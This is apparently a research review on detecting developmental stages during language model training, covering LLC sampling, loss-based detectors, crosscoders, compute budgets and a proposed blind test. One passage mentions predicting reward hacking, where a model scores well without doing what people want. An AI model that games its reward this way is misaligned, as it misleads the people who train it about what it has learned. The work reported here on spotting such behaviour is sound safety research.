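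A much simpler quantity, the sum of squared weights, also changed at the right times. Its curve bent at each of the three periods, and anyone can compute it without knowing the task. A detector could therefore have drawn attention to the hidden period, although the researchers already knew the boundaries when they noticed the bends. But the size of the weights didn't reflect the switches in the mouse-and-cheese experiment, so it isn't a reliable detector in general. Even where the curve does bend, the bend doesn't show that the network has started to rotate angles.

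### Blocking a structure while it forms

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues, 2023) shows what an intervention during training can add. The paper studies BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. The team measured this syntactic attention by comparing the heads' strongest links with those in a human-annotated parse. They tested the model's grasp of grammar separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable.

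The loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this fall, and accuracy on BLiMP jumped shortly afterwards. The two tests separated an internal change from the change in ability that followed it, whereas the loss alone would have shown only one interval of change. The team dated each jump with the sharpest-bend rule later used in POLCA, which correctly marks the start of a jump when scores rise, as these do.

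There was still reason to doubt that the attention mattered, because models trained from different random starting points didn't have better grammar when they had more of it. The team therefore added a term to the training loss:

λ Σ γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words and γ is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. These are the averages over three runs of each kind after 100,000 steps:

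| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalizing attention between linked words throughout training removed both jumps and left the model with worse grammar. This is direct evidence that the structure contributes to the ability, which matching curves alone could not provide. The paper calls the structure necessary for grammatical capabilities, but that is too strong for the benchmark as a whole, because models trained with the penalty still scored 67%, where random guessing would score 50%. The penalty also restricts any other use the model might make of this attention, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with grammar.

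The intervention also exposed an abrupt improvement, at about 6,000 steps, that ordinary training had hidden. Models under the penalty apparently found another strategy that competes with syntactic attention. Lifting the penalty before this change did no harm and could help for a while, but lifting it during the change produced the worst models on every measure. If this holds more widely, developers have a reason to detect transitions even when they don't plan to analyse them, because a transition may be a bad time to alter the training settings.

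### The same algorithm with different heads

Small networks trained for one purpose may be unusually easy to follow. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circuits for four simple tasks in public Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. In the best-studied task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

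The team used an automatic method to estimate how much each connection between heads and perceptrons contributed to a task. They then looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance, and repeated this at each checkpoint.

The relevant heads appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and the heads that copy the correct name formed between about 2 and 8 billion. The saved checkpoints in that range are about 2 billion tokens apart, so considerable differences in timing could go undetected.

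A circuit's components kept changing after it formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-copying head appeared at 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped copying names at 30 billion. Late in training, another head stopped helping the model continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", just as a head in a later layer took over. Performance on the tasks held steady through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm had changed too. They worked out the steps of the name task in the finished model, then measured how much of the effect at each step passed through the expected types of head at earlier checkpoints. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer, with no dramatic shifts after the circuit first formed. This is encouraging for applying one analysis to many checkpoints, but the team tested the algorithm's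 stability on only one task. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may behave differently.

These handovers can cause errors in both approaches. A team that tracks one head might report that the model has lost a skill it still has, so testing for the function across all heads is safer. A detector that measures heads separately could flag the same handover as a major event, even though the model's answers and algorithm had not changed.

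### Sharp scores from smooth changes

Tracking also requires a score, and some scores make smooth progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. According to Hong and Hong, most of the jumps became smooth curves when the three researchers replotted the results with continuous measures, though they allowed that some discontinuities might be real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives exact match, which counts an answer only if all of it is right, as a typical source of the problem.

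The same arithmetic applies to training steps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰, which rises from 0.1% to 3% as *p* goes from 50% to 70%, then to 35% as *p* reaches 90%. A team that plotted perfect answers would see the ability appear suddenly, even though the model had improved steadily on every token.

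Later work found that this doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports discontinuities regardless of the metric on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. But comparing a few model sizes can't show how abrupt a change is, so evidence from checkpoints is more useful here. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the probabilities all started to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. All-or-nothing marking therefore didn't cause the change in trend, though that change wasn't necessarily a sudden jump.

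*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seeds. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models' results fell into two groups. The two groups also appeared when each model was scored by its largest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously with the model's predictions. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues likewise report that the transitions in BERT still appeared when they used continuous measures.

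A continuous score can still make a change look sharper than it is. The attention weights in an induction test, for example, come from a softmax. Suppose the correct token competes with 99 others whose attention scores are all equal to each other. If its lead over them grows steadily from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, its share of the attention goes from 7% to 36%, 80% and 97%. A plot of that share would rise fairly sharply in the middle. Plotting the scores before the softmax would show that the lead grew at a constant rate.

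The right score also depends on its purpose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a metric's relation to mastery of the task matters as well as its mathematical form. Exact match may be a good guide to when a model becomes dangerous, even though it doesn't reliably show when a mechanism formed. For example, a program that exploits a security flaw may be useless until every line works, so the people it affects would face a real jump in what the model can do. Detectors that use the average loss or per-token losses avoid all-or-nothing marking, but they could miss the moment when a smoothly improving skill becomes usable.

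### Sudden change from interacting parts

A change can be sharp under any reasonable score even if no single part of the model forms suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to label images. Each sequence contained two images with their labels, followed by another copy of one of the images. The labels were random, so the model had to look back for the matching image. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the sequence. Then its loss dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed.

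To find out why the drop was sudden, the team used a method they call clamping, which fixes one part of the computation at its ideal form from the start of training and lets the model learn the rest. The plateau and drop remained when they fixed only the previous-token attention. When they fixed the whole first-layer computation, the drop took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When the model had to learn only to copy the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

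Singh and colleagues concluded that three abilities interact: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the current image to an earlier one, and copying the label. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two. The model learns each ability smoothly, or nearly so, when the other two are in place. The experiments also explained delays in the drop, because more kinds of image made matching harder to learn and more labels made copying harder.

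A product of three numbers illustrates this interaction. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are trained to have a product of 1, with loss ½(1 − *abc*)². Under gradient descent, *a* grows at a rate proportional to (1 − *abc*)*bc*, so it barely moves while *b* and *c* are small. If all three start at 0.1 and follow the gradient, they take about 5 units of time to reach 0.2, another 3 to reach 0.5, and only 1.4 more to reach 0.9. The loss falls from 0.499 to 0.492 in the first period, to 0.38 in the second, and to 0.04 in the third. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1, *a* approaches 1 with no plateau.

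The three numbers in this example speed up together in the full run, so smooth learning under clamping doesn't prove that each part grew gradually in ordinary training. It shows only that the drop can be explained without any part changing suddenly on its own. Grokking is a clearer case of a circuit being largely in place before performance jumped. In both cases, a team that searches a flagged interval for a newly formed part may not find one. It should also look for existing parts that have begun to work together, and run its probes on checkpoints from well before the interval.

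The image-labelling model also had more induction heads than it needed. Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads barely affected its accuracy. It got about 98% of answers right without the strongest head, and about the same with that head alone. Because the heads' contributions add up, the usual test of switching off one head at a time could have led researchers to dismiss most of them as irrelevant. Switching off all the heads except one showed much more clearly what each contributed.

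### What a chosen test leaves out

Running many tests can reduce the number of changes that tracking misses. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a language model on 100 million words and followed all 67 grammatical contrasts in BLiMP. For each contrast, they compared the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, on acceptable and unacceptable sentences. On 34 contrasts the model favoured the acceptable sentences both early and late in training. On nine it favoured the unacceptable sentences early and the acceptable ones late. On the other 24 it favoured the unacceptable sentences on average in both periods, though on one of these it favoured the acceptable sentences by the end.

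A general detector might have registered these early changes, but it could not have shown that the model was learning the wrong preference. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model first learns which words tend to follow each other, and that this sometimes leads it to favour the unacceptable sentence. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is acceptable and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. This would fit the early bigram stage that Hoogland and colleagues found with the LLC. Manna and colleagues judged that the explanation fitted 42 of the 44 contrasts they considered suitable, but they did so by inspecting the sentences, already knowing how the model had done. They plan a fairer test with a bigram model.

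Even when a skill is chosen in advance, it can be hard to tell when it changed. The team used two standard methods to find a change point in the perplexity gap, and they often disagreed. For one contrast involving questions, one method put the change at step 350 and the other at step 9,750. For the nine contrasts that the model corrected, the two methods' average dates were about 20,400 and 7,000. The team preferred the method that gave step 350 because it separated the groups of contrasts more clearly. But that method picks the point where the average gap before and after differs most, and it doesn't account for how few checkpoints may lie on one side. A few noisy values near either end can therefore determine the date. The team's conclusion that grammar takes shape around steps 5,000 to 7,000 needs to be confirmed with more closely spaced checkpoints and repeated runs.

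Even a large set of tests is limited to what its designers had in mind, and BLiMP covers only grammar. A test can also identify a part correctly but give a narrow idea of what it does. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the test for copying repeated random tokens and also helped to translate between languages or match abstract patterns. The induction score alone would not have revealed those other uses.

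The same study includes an example of what tracking can miss. In a six-layer model, the team noticed an unusual head that developed in the second half of training. It was not an induction head, but removing it had an effect similar to reversing the change the induction heads had caused. The team found it by measuring the effect of removing each head, and could not say what it did.

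## What detection costs and what it saves

Detecting first saves effort only if the detector takes less work to run than the close analysis it replaces. Hoogland and colleagues trained their two-layer language model in about 6 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Estimating its LLC curve took about 200 hours on the same kind of processor, and the one-layer model's curve took another 125.

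### Compute for one LLC curve

The sampler takes most of this time. At each checkpoint, the team ran 20 chains, or independent runs of the sampler, of 200 steps each, for a total of 4,000 steps. Each step needs a gradient on a batch of 100 texts, just as a training step does, so sampling a dozen checkpoints takes about as much computing as the 50,000 steps of training. Sampling 500 checkpoints takes 2 million steps, 40 times as many as training, which roughly fits the reported hours.

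For the regression model, step counts understate how much computation sampling took relative to training. Each checkpoint took 50,000 sampler steps, a tenth of the 500,000 in training, but the sampler's batches held 1,024 sequences and the training batches only 256. Sampling at one checkpoint therefore processed 40% as many sequences as the whole training run, and the team saved 190 checkpoints. The sampling still took only up to 72 CPU-hours because the model is so small.

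For repeat runs of the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains and cut the estimation time to about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's specialised processor, compared with 1.5 hours for training. Even one chain of 200 steps at each of 500 checkpoints would amount to twice the training run, so they probably used fewer checkpoints or shorter chains as well. The first four stages still appeared in every run. The original 200-hour estimate was evidently more precise than it needed to be to find those stages, though extra noise may be why the last stage split further in some repeat runs.

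Longer runs change the comparison. Hoogland and colleagues expect a reliable estimate to need between 100 and 10,000 sampler steps per checkpoint, whatever the size of the model. If the checkpoints are logarithmically spaced, the cost of a curve grows in proportion to

*S* × *C* × *T* × log *N*,

where *S* is the cost of one training step, *C* the number of chains, *T* the steps per chain and *N* the length of training. With ten checkpoints per doubling of training time and 4,000 sampler steps at each, the figures are:

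| Training steps | Checkpoints | Sampler steps | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 156 | 624,000 | 12 times |
| 500,000 | 189 | 756,000 | 1.5 times |
| 5 million | 223 | 892,000 | 18% |

The share falls because the team makes estimates less often late in training. Neighbouring checkpoints are about 3,300 steps apart at the end of the shortest run and 330,000 apart at the end of the longest. A change lasting 10,000 steps could easily fall between two checkpoints late in the longest run. Estimating every 100 steps throughout would take 40 times as much compute as training, however long the run was.

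### Tuning the sampler

Before estimating anything, researchers have to tune the sampler's step size, inverse temperature and tether strength together. The step size must be large enough for the estimate to settle within each chain but not so large that the estimate diverges, and the right value depends on the inverse temperature. The tether must be tight enough to prevent negative estimates.

Hoogland and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of settings at a single checkpoint of the regression model, then tested their choice on earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can fail near the start. Part of the work is judging plots by eye. Carroll and colleagues used plots of the sampler's loss to decide how many early steps to discard, and settled on 2,500 of the 4,000 in each chain. Their estimates took about one TPU-hour per training run.

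Settings that suit one model may not suit the next. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes that varied 300-fold across five experiments, from 0.003 down to 0.00001. Tuning was still not routine in November 2026. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes sweeping settings over several checkpoints until one combination worked at all of them, then inspecting the loss plots from every checkpoint. It leaves the best way to tune for future work.

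According to *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of sampling methods, the standard sampler can return plausible but wrong estimates when its steps are too large. This is worse than an obvious failure because it can go unnoticed. A version that adapts the step size to each weight gave steadier curves over a range of settings, and it failed obviously when its steps were too large, by returning invalid numbers.

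A single well-tuned curve may also not be enough. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) argues that a curve made at one tether strength can be informative, but that a team needs curves at several strengths to tell which features persist across scales. Using three strengths would triple the computation.

### Detectors that need only losses

A loss-based detector avoids the sampler and most of the tuning. As a rule of thumb, computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, which also needs a gradient. Computing the loss on a million tokens at each of 500 checkpoints would take about 3% of the computation used to train Hoogland and colleagues' language model, or some 12 minutes on an A100. That is a thousandth of the time their LLC curve took. If the team records these losses during training, it doesn't have to reload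 the checkpoints.

Measuring distances between outputs takes about the same amount of compute, because the same calculation produces the next-token probabilities. POLCA takes more, because it also needs gradients for individual tokens and a search for directions of high curvature. It would be sensible to run the loss-based detectors first and save the sampler for stretches where they detect nothing. The LLC can add the most there, as it did in the later stages of the regression model.

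### A worked budget

Researchers' time may be a tighter limit than computing, so this example, with invented numbers, counts hours of work. A team has 200 evenly spaced checkpoints and needs 10 hours to analyse one closely. Important changes happen at 10 of them, and the team can find each change only by analysing the checkpoint where it happens. Setting up and running a detector takes 40 hours. The detector flags 20 checkpoints, including 6 of the 10 that matter, so it misses 40% of the changes, and 70% of its flags are false alarms. Running the detector and analysing every flagged checkpoint takes 240 hours in total, and the team finds six changes.

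Without the detector, the team could spend the same 240 hours on 24 close analyses. Evenly spaced, these would find 1.2 changes on average. In general, the detector beats even spacing if the share of changes it catches is greater than

(*F* + *D*/*a*) / *K*,

where *F* is the number of flagged checkpoints, *D* the hours spent on the detector, *a* the hours per close analysis and *K* the number of checkpoints. Here the threshold is 24/200, or 12%. A detector could miss almost nine changes in ten and still be worth using.

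Logarithmic spacing is much harder to beat if changes cluster early, and there is some evidence that they do. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most of the features they followed in two Pythia models began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Suppose that 7 of the 10 changes in the example fall within the first 20 checkpoints. A logarithmic schedule would put 12 of its 24 analyses there and find 4.4 changes on average. That is still fewer than the six found with the detector, but more than a detector that caught only four.

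Another option is to test every checkpoint with a metric built for one known change. If a metric takes 20 hours to build and 3 minutes to run on each checkpoint, it takes 30 hours in total, and the team has time for eight metrics. This approach finds more changes than the detector if the team can name more than six of the ten in advance. Closely analysing all 200 checkpoints would find all ten changes but take 2,000 hours. Each of the four extra changes would take 440 additional hours to find, which might be worthwhile if one of them were a dangerous capability.

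The example understates the value of evenly spaced analyses, because structures often last. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues followed persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints they used. A team that analysed every tenth checkpoint could therefore notice that something new had appeared since the last one, then keep halving the gap to find out when, which takes three or four more analyses per change. Finding and dating all ten changes would need about 55 analyses, or 55 hours per change, compared with 40 for the detector, which misses four of them. Detectors have a clearer advantage with temporary states, such as the general solution that some of Carroll and colleagues' transformers later abandoned, because later checkpoints may hold no trace of them.

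Hoogland and colleagues don't report a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for the LLC, and the other detector studies discussed so far don't report them for flagged moments either. The number of important changes in a real run is also unknown. Misses are especially hard to measure because someone has to analyse checkpoints the detector did not flag. If our team picked 20 of its 180 unflagged checkpoints at random, it would have a 62% chance of finding none of the four missed changes, and might conclude that the detector had missed nothing.

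### Dictionaries that span checkpoints

The case for detecting first also depends on close analysis staying slow. In *Developmental interpretability ≠ interpretability-over-time*, Hoogland gives a different, practical reason for the agenda's early focus on training. The LLC is a single number, so researchers followed it over time to get more information from a coarse measure. His group's newer tools do not always need the training history, and other researchers have built tools that interpret many checkpoints at once.

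One of these is the crosscoder. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce dictionaries of features that are hard to match, so a crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all the checkpoints:

*f* = σ(Σₜ *E*ₜ*a*ₜ + *b*),  *â*ₜ = *D*ₜ*f* + *c*ₜ.

Here *a*ₜ holds the activations of checkpoint *t*, the matrix *E*ₜ encodes them, and σ keeps only a few features active. The checkpoints share the features *f*, but each has its own matrix *D*ₜ for rebuilding its activations. The constants *b* and *c*ₜ are also learned. Each feature has one column in *D*ₜ, whose length indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *t*. This length stays close to zero until the feature forms.

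Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints. Some features emerged gradually and others abruptly. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the smaller model's performance on tasks such as subject-verb agreement. A team using this method learns roughly when a feature appeared and what it responds to, without running a detector first.

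The memory and computing a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which is why Ge and colleagues used only 32. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 features and about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model itself. But it trained on 800 million tokens, compared with the model's 300 billion, so it needed roughly 8% of the computing used to train the model. Running the LLC sampler for 4,000 steps at the same 32 checkpoints would need about 4% of that computing with batches the size of Hoogland and colleagues', or 90% with Pythia's larger ones. So for this model, it isn't clear that detection takes less computing than a first pass at interpretation.

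In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) selected checkpoints before interpreting them. They used jumps in grammatical accuracy and shifts in middle-layer activations to choose four checkpoints for each of three models with about a billion parameters, then trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of those checkpoints. A pair took about 6 A100-hours and a triplet about 12. Selection avoided comparing every neighbouring pair of Pythia-1B's 154 checkpoints, which would have taken around 920 A100-hours for that one layer.

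Pythia-1B's accuracy levelled off at 4 billion tokens, but new grammatical features continued to form between then and 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues saw these features because they always included the final checkpoint. A team that studied only the jumps in accuracy would have missed them.

A crosscoder can also serve as the detector. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one to the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final hidden state into a score for each token. Fitting it requires only the saved weights, not text. They combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints into a score that is high only when several kinds of change coincide. To see what chance alignment would produce, they recomputed the score after shifting each measure in time separately. In Pythia, the score picked out a window between about steps 512 and 1,600. Probes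 then showed that the readout was starting to group words into categories, such as nouns for animals.

The same study shows a problem with detectors built from losses or outputs. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B ranks "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the final model's readout to the same hidden state, "are" ranked higher. The hidden state already contained the information, but the early readout didn't express it. A sudden fall in the loss may therefore reflect a change in the readout, in which case a team searching the attention heads in that interval for a newly learned skill would be looking in the wrong place.

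### When agents do the interpreting

AI agents could reduce the hours per close analysis much further. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits with known workings. For each part of a circuit, the agent examined its activity, proposed a function and wrote code to test the idea. With the best model for each measure, the agents assigned the right type of function to 79% of the parts and correctly described what 83% of the circuits did. The three commercial models cost $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit.

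These prices don't include locating each circuit, which Khan and colleagues did beforehand. The agents were also less reliable at testing explanations than at proposing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without error. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the most benchmark circuits correctly, yet on a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, it got seven of ten parts wrong. It often treated a signal as a cause when the signal merely correlated with the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight of the same ten parts right and two partly right. Newer models may do better, but a team would still need to check their experiments.

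Other agents, such as those in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), search for features as well as explaining them. They repeatedly test competing descriptions, which produced better results than writing a description in one attempt. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) used agents to describe individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than any in the LLC studies. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing similar passages would be a harder test, and a list of neuron descriptions doesn't yet explain how a skill works.

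If agents make close analysis cheaper, the detector in the worked budget has to be better to justify its 40 hours:

| Hours per close analysis | Evenly spaced analyses for the same budget | Share of changes the detector must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 12% |
| 1 | 60 | 30% |
| ¼ | 180 | 90% |

If analysing a checkpoint takes less than about 13 minutes, analysing all 200 is faster than using the detector. In terms of time, this is the strongest argument against detecting first, although it applies less to a loss-based detector that takes an hour to set up.

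Someone would still have to decide which findings matter. Reading descriptions of all 98,304 features in Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder would take more than 1,600 hours at one minute each. A detector could shorten the list to features that formed during a flagged interval. But the LLC and the average loss give little weight to rare skills, so the shorter list could leave out the features a safety team most needs to see. Bayazit and colleagues instead rank features by how much each affects performance on a chosen task, and compare that effect across checkpoints. This comes closer to measuring importance, but someone has to choose the task first.

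Interpretation that needs few resources could also supply the missing error rates. Agents could analyse every checkpoint of a small model, and researchers could verify the changes the agents report, then count how many of the verified changes each detector had caught.

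## Whether the method scales to large models

Error rates from a small model would guide work on a large one only if detectors behave similarly at both sizes, and they might not. A team may be unable to run the detector on the large model at all. The team may get a curve with no distinct intervals because too much is changing at once. Or it may get clear intervals but be unable to work out what changed in them.

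### Running the sampler on billions of parameters

In February 2025, Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023 to apply SLT to AI safety, reported that its sampling methods had scaled to models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements, although Timaeus had worried that larger models would need far more. Sampling takes more memory than training, but the organisation's rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. It hoped to reach tens of billions of parameters during 2025, which would still be short of frontier models, which it put at hundreds of billions.

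Published results support the claim up to 6.9 billion parameters. For Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used four chains of 100 steps per estimate. For the largest model, each estimate took about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU. At those settings, computing an LLC curve from all 154 public checkpoints would process little more than 1% as many tokens as training did, so it is practical at this size.

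It is less clear what the curve measures. The paper describes several "serious problems" with current practice. Theorems about the sampler assume conditions, such as long chains and shrinking steps, that researchers cannot always meet. The inverse temperature affects the estimate, although in theory it should cancel out. The estimates are also in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which the paper describes as unrealistic.

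As in the small language model, the sampler moves far from the checkpoint, mostly to weights that perform much worse. With *n*β = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's, so a typical correct token gets about 1/28 of the probability the checkpoint gave it.

Ji and colleagues had the same difficulty. They ran the sampler on every attention head, perceptron and complete layer of Pythia-1B, and on the whole model, at all 154 checkpoints and for two versions of their bracket task, which gave 49,588 estimates. But the chains moved the weights well outside the region the team had defined as local, so the team treats the results as responses to a larger disturbance rather than as local measurements.

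Barez and colleagues write in their November 2026 survey that refined LLCs take a lot of compute to estimate and have been demonstrated only on toy models. They also write that the LLC can be estimated at scale, but there they mean the LLC of a whole network. The sweep of Pythia-1B had the form of a refined LLC, since it restricted the weights to one part of the model and the loss to one kind of token. So the computation can be run at a billion parameters, but it has not yet produced local measurements at that size. Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but only for finished checkpoints.

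A detector can work without an accurate LLC estimate, provided its reading changes when the model's structure does. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* offers a partial check of this by measuring how coarsely the weights could be rounded before the loss rose by 0.5 nats. In theory, a model with a higher LLC needs more bits per weight, and the checkpoints with higher estimates did tolerate less rounding. Linear fits to this relationship over selected ranges of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98.

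This correlation is less decisive than it looks, because both quantities rose during training, and two steadily rising curves will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. For detection, it would be more useful to know whether the two curves bend at the same steps.

### Many abrupt gains, one smooth curve

In Pythia models with more than 70 million parameters, the LLC rose smoothly from step 2,000 to step 90,000, the only period the published curves cover. This is discouraging for a team that wants to draw boundaries between stages, since Hoogland and colleagues used peaks, troughs and plateaus to find the boundaries in their small transformers. But the curves start too late to show whether early training has distinct stages in models of this size. By step 2,000, most of the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues tracked already had induction heads, and the window that He and colleagues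 found in the readout had closed.

The curves cover most of the period in which Ge and colleagues saw induction features form in Pythia-6.9B, but the detector gave no obvious signal there. The most conspicuous reading was a very large estimate at step 90,000 for the smallest model, Pythia-14M. The researchers attributed it to unstable training and left that checkpoint out of most of their comparisons.

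If a model learned many things abruptly, one would expect its loss curve to be smooth. Eric Michaud and co-workers proposed in 2023 that models acquire capabilities in discrete units, an idea known as the quantisation model of neural scaling. As Barez and colleagues explain it, a model may acquire each unit suddenly, but the units matter for different shares of the data, so their combined effect on the loss can still be smooth.

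Suppose every token needs exactly one skill, and a fraction 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of tokens need skill *k*. The first skill covers half of all tokens, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the fractions add up to one. Without the right skill, the model's loss on a token is 3 nats higher. Suppose also that the model learns each skill in a single step, once it has seen enough examples, so that it learns skill *k* at step 10*k*(*k* + 1). Once the model has learned *n* skills, its average loss is 3/(*n* + 1) nats above its final value.

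| Training step | Skills learned | Tokens that need the newest skill | Loss still to be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 90 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 31 | 1 in 992 | 0.094 |
| 50,000 | 70 | 1 in 4,970 | 0.042 |

Every improvement in this model is a jump, yet the remaining loss plots as a smooth curve, close to 9.5 divided by the square root of the step number. After step 10,000, no single skill lowers the average loss by more than 0.003 nats.

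The LLC would be little better as a detector here. If each skill raised it by the same amount, the curve would have 70 equal steps by the end, each 1.4% of the total height, and a little noise would hide them. In practice the sampler gives rare skills less weight, so the later steps would be even smaller. A smooth LLC curve could therefore come from skills being learned abruptly one after another or from learning that is gradual throughout.

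Losses on individual tokens provide some evidence for abrupt learning. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chang and co-workers that followed a million held-out tokens through five pretraining runs. The models generally learned frequent tokens earlier, as the quantisation model predicts. Some tokens' losses rose or fell suddenly at consistent points in different runs, which makes it less likely that the jumps were noise.

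If large models do learn this way, the concern in the original agenda that transitions may be too frequent to be useful becomes serious. In the example, the model learns 39 skills between steps 10,000 and 50,000, or about one every thousand steps. If each skill took 2,000 steps to form instead of one step, about two would usually be forming at once, so the team would have no quiet stretches of training to skip.

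The usual reply is that a finer detector can separate the changes. Skill 50 lowers the loss by 3 nats on the tokens it affects, but those are only one token in 2,550, so the average loss falls by only 0.0012 nats. A detector that tracked the loss on those tokens separately would show a clear drop at step 25,500. POLCA, data-refined LLCs and susceptibilities are all attempts to separate changes in roughly this way.

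This answers only half the objection, because a team that separates 70 changes has 70 intervals to examine and still has to choose among them. Ranking the changes by their effect on the average loss would favour common skills and put a rare but dangerous one near the bottom. It may be better to choose a domain in advance and run the detector only on text from it. A team worried about cyberattacks, for example, could follow losses on thousands of tokens from security code without specifying which skill it expected to find. The search would be somewhat less general, but the list of changes would be short enough to study.

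The example also assumes that skills are independent, which favours the view that the method won't scale. If many skills depend on one mechanism, they may improve together once it forms, and the change may be large enough to show in a coarse curve. Induction heads seem to work like this in small models, where their formation improves predictions across many kinds of text. So a coarse detector might find the mechanisms that other skills depend on, even in a model that is learning thousands of smaller things.

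### Evidence gathered after the fact

Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective, and say that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

The multigram circuit in the small language model is a partial exception, since nobody had described it before Wang and colleagues followed up a flagged stage of training. But they found it long after the run had ended, too late to serve as a warning, and no comparable discovery has come from an LLC curve for a model with billions of parameters.

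The procedure for drawing boundaries would have to change before it could give warnings. Hoogland and colleagues used the complete curve, but a team watching a live run would see only the part so far. At step 6,500 of the small language model's training, the team could not have told a peak from a pause. The fall that followed was slight, so much of the stage that began there would have passed before the team was confident of the peak.

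Other kinds of research on training have made real forecasts, so the standard is not impossible. The Pythia team predicted that their models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. Their first experiments found that order made no difference, but according to Biderman and colleagues, later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Barez and colleagues also describe a statistical model that used signs such as the diversity of outputs to predict later reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what people want. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would rate the first as the higher risk 82% of the time.

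A blind, preregistered test of a detector could work as follows.

1. The detection team tunes its method on a small model. It then publishes the detector, the sampler settings, the boundary rule and the deadline for announcing each interval.
2. A second team trains a large model on ordinary text mixed with material for ten artificial skills, such as invented ciphers. Each cipher appears at a different frequency throughout training, so the skills should form at different times. The second team tracks each one with its own test and keeps the results secret.
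3. The detection team receives readings only up to the current step and announces intervals while training continues.
4. Interpreters receive the flagged intervals mixed with an equal number of unflagged ones. They don't know which are which, and they spend the same number of hours on each.
5. The teams compare their records and count the skills caught, the skills missed and the false alarms. They do the same for the ordinary loss and for checkpoints chosen without a detector.

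If the flagged intervals covered a fifth of the run, about two of the ten skills would fall inside them by chance. The probability of six or more doing so by chance is less than 1%. This calculation doesn't work for Hoogland and colleagues' results because their stages covered the whole run.

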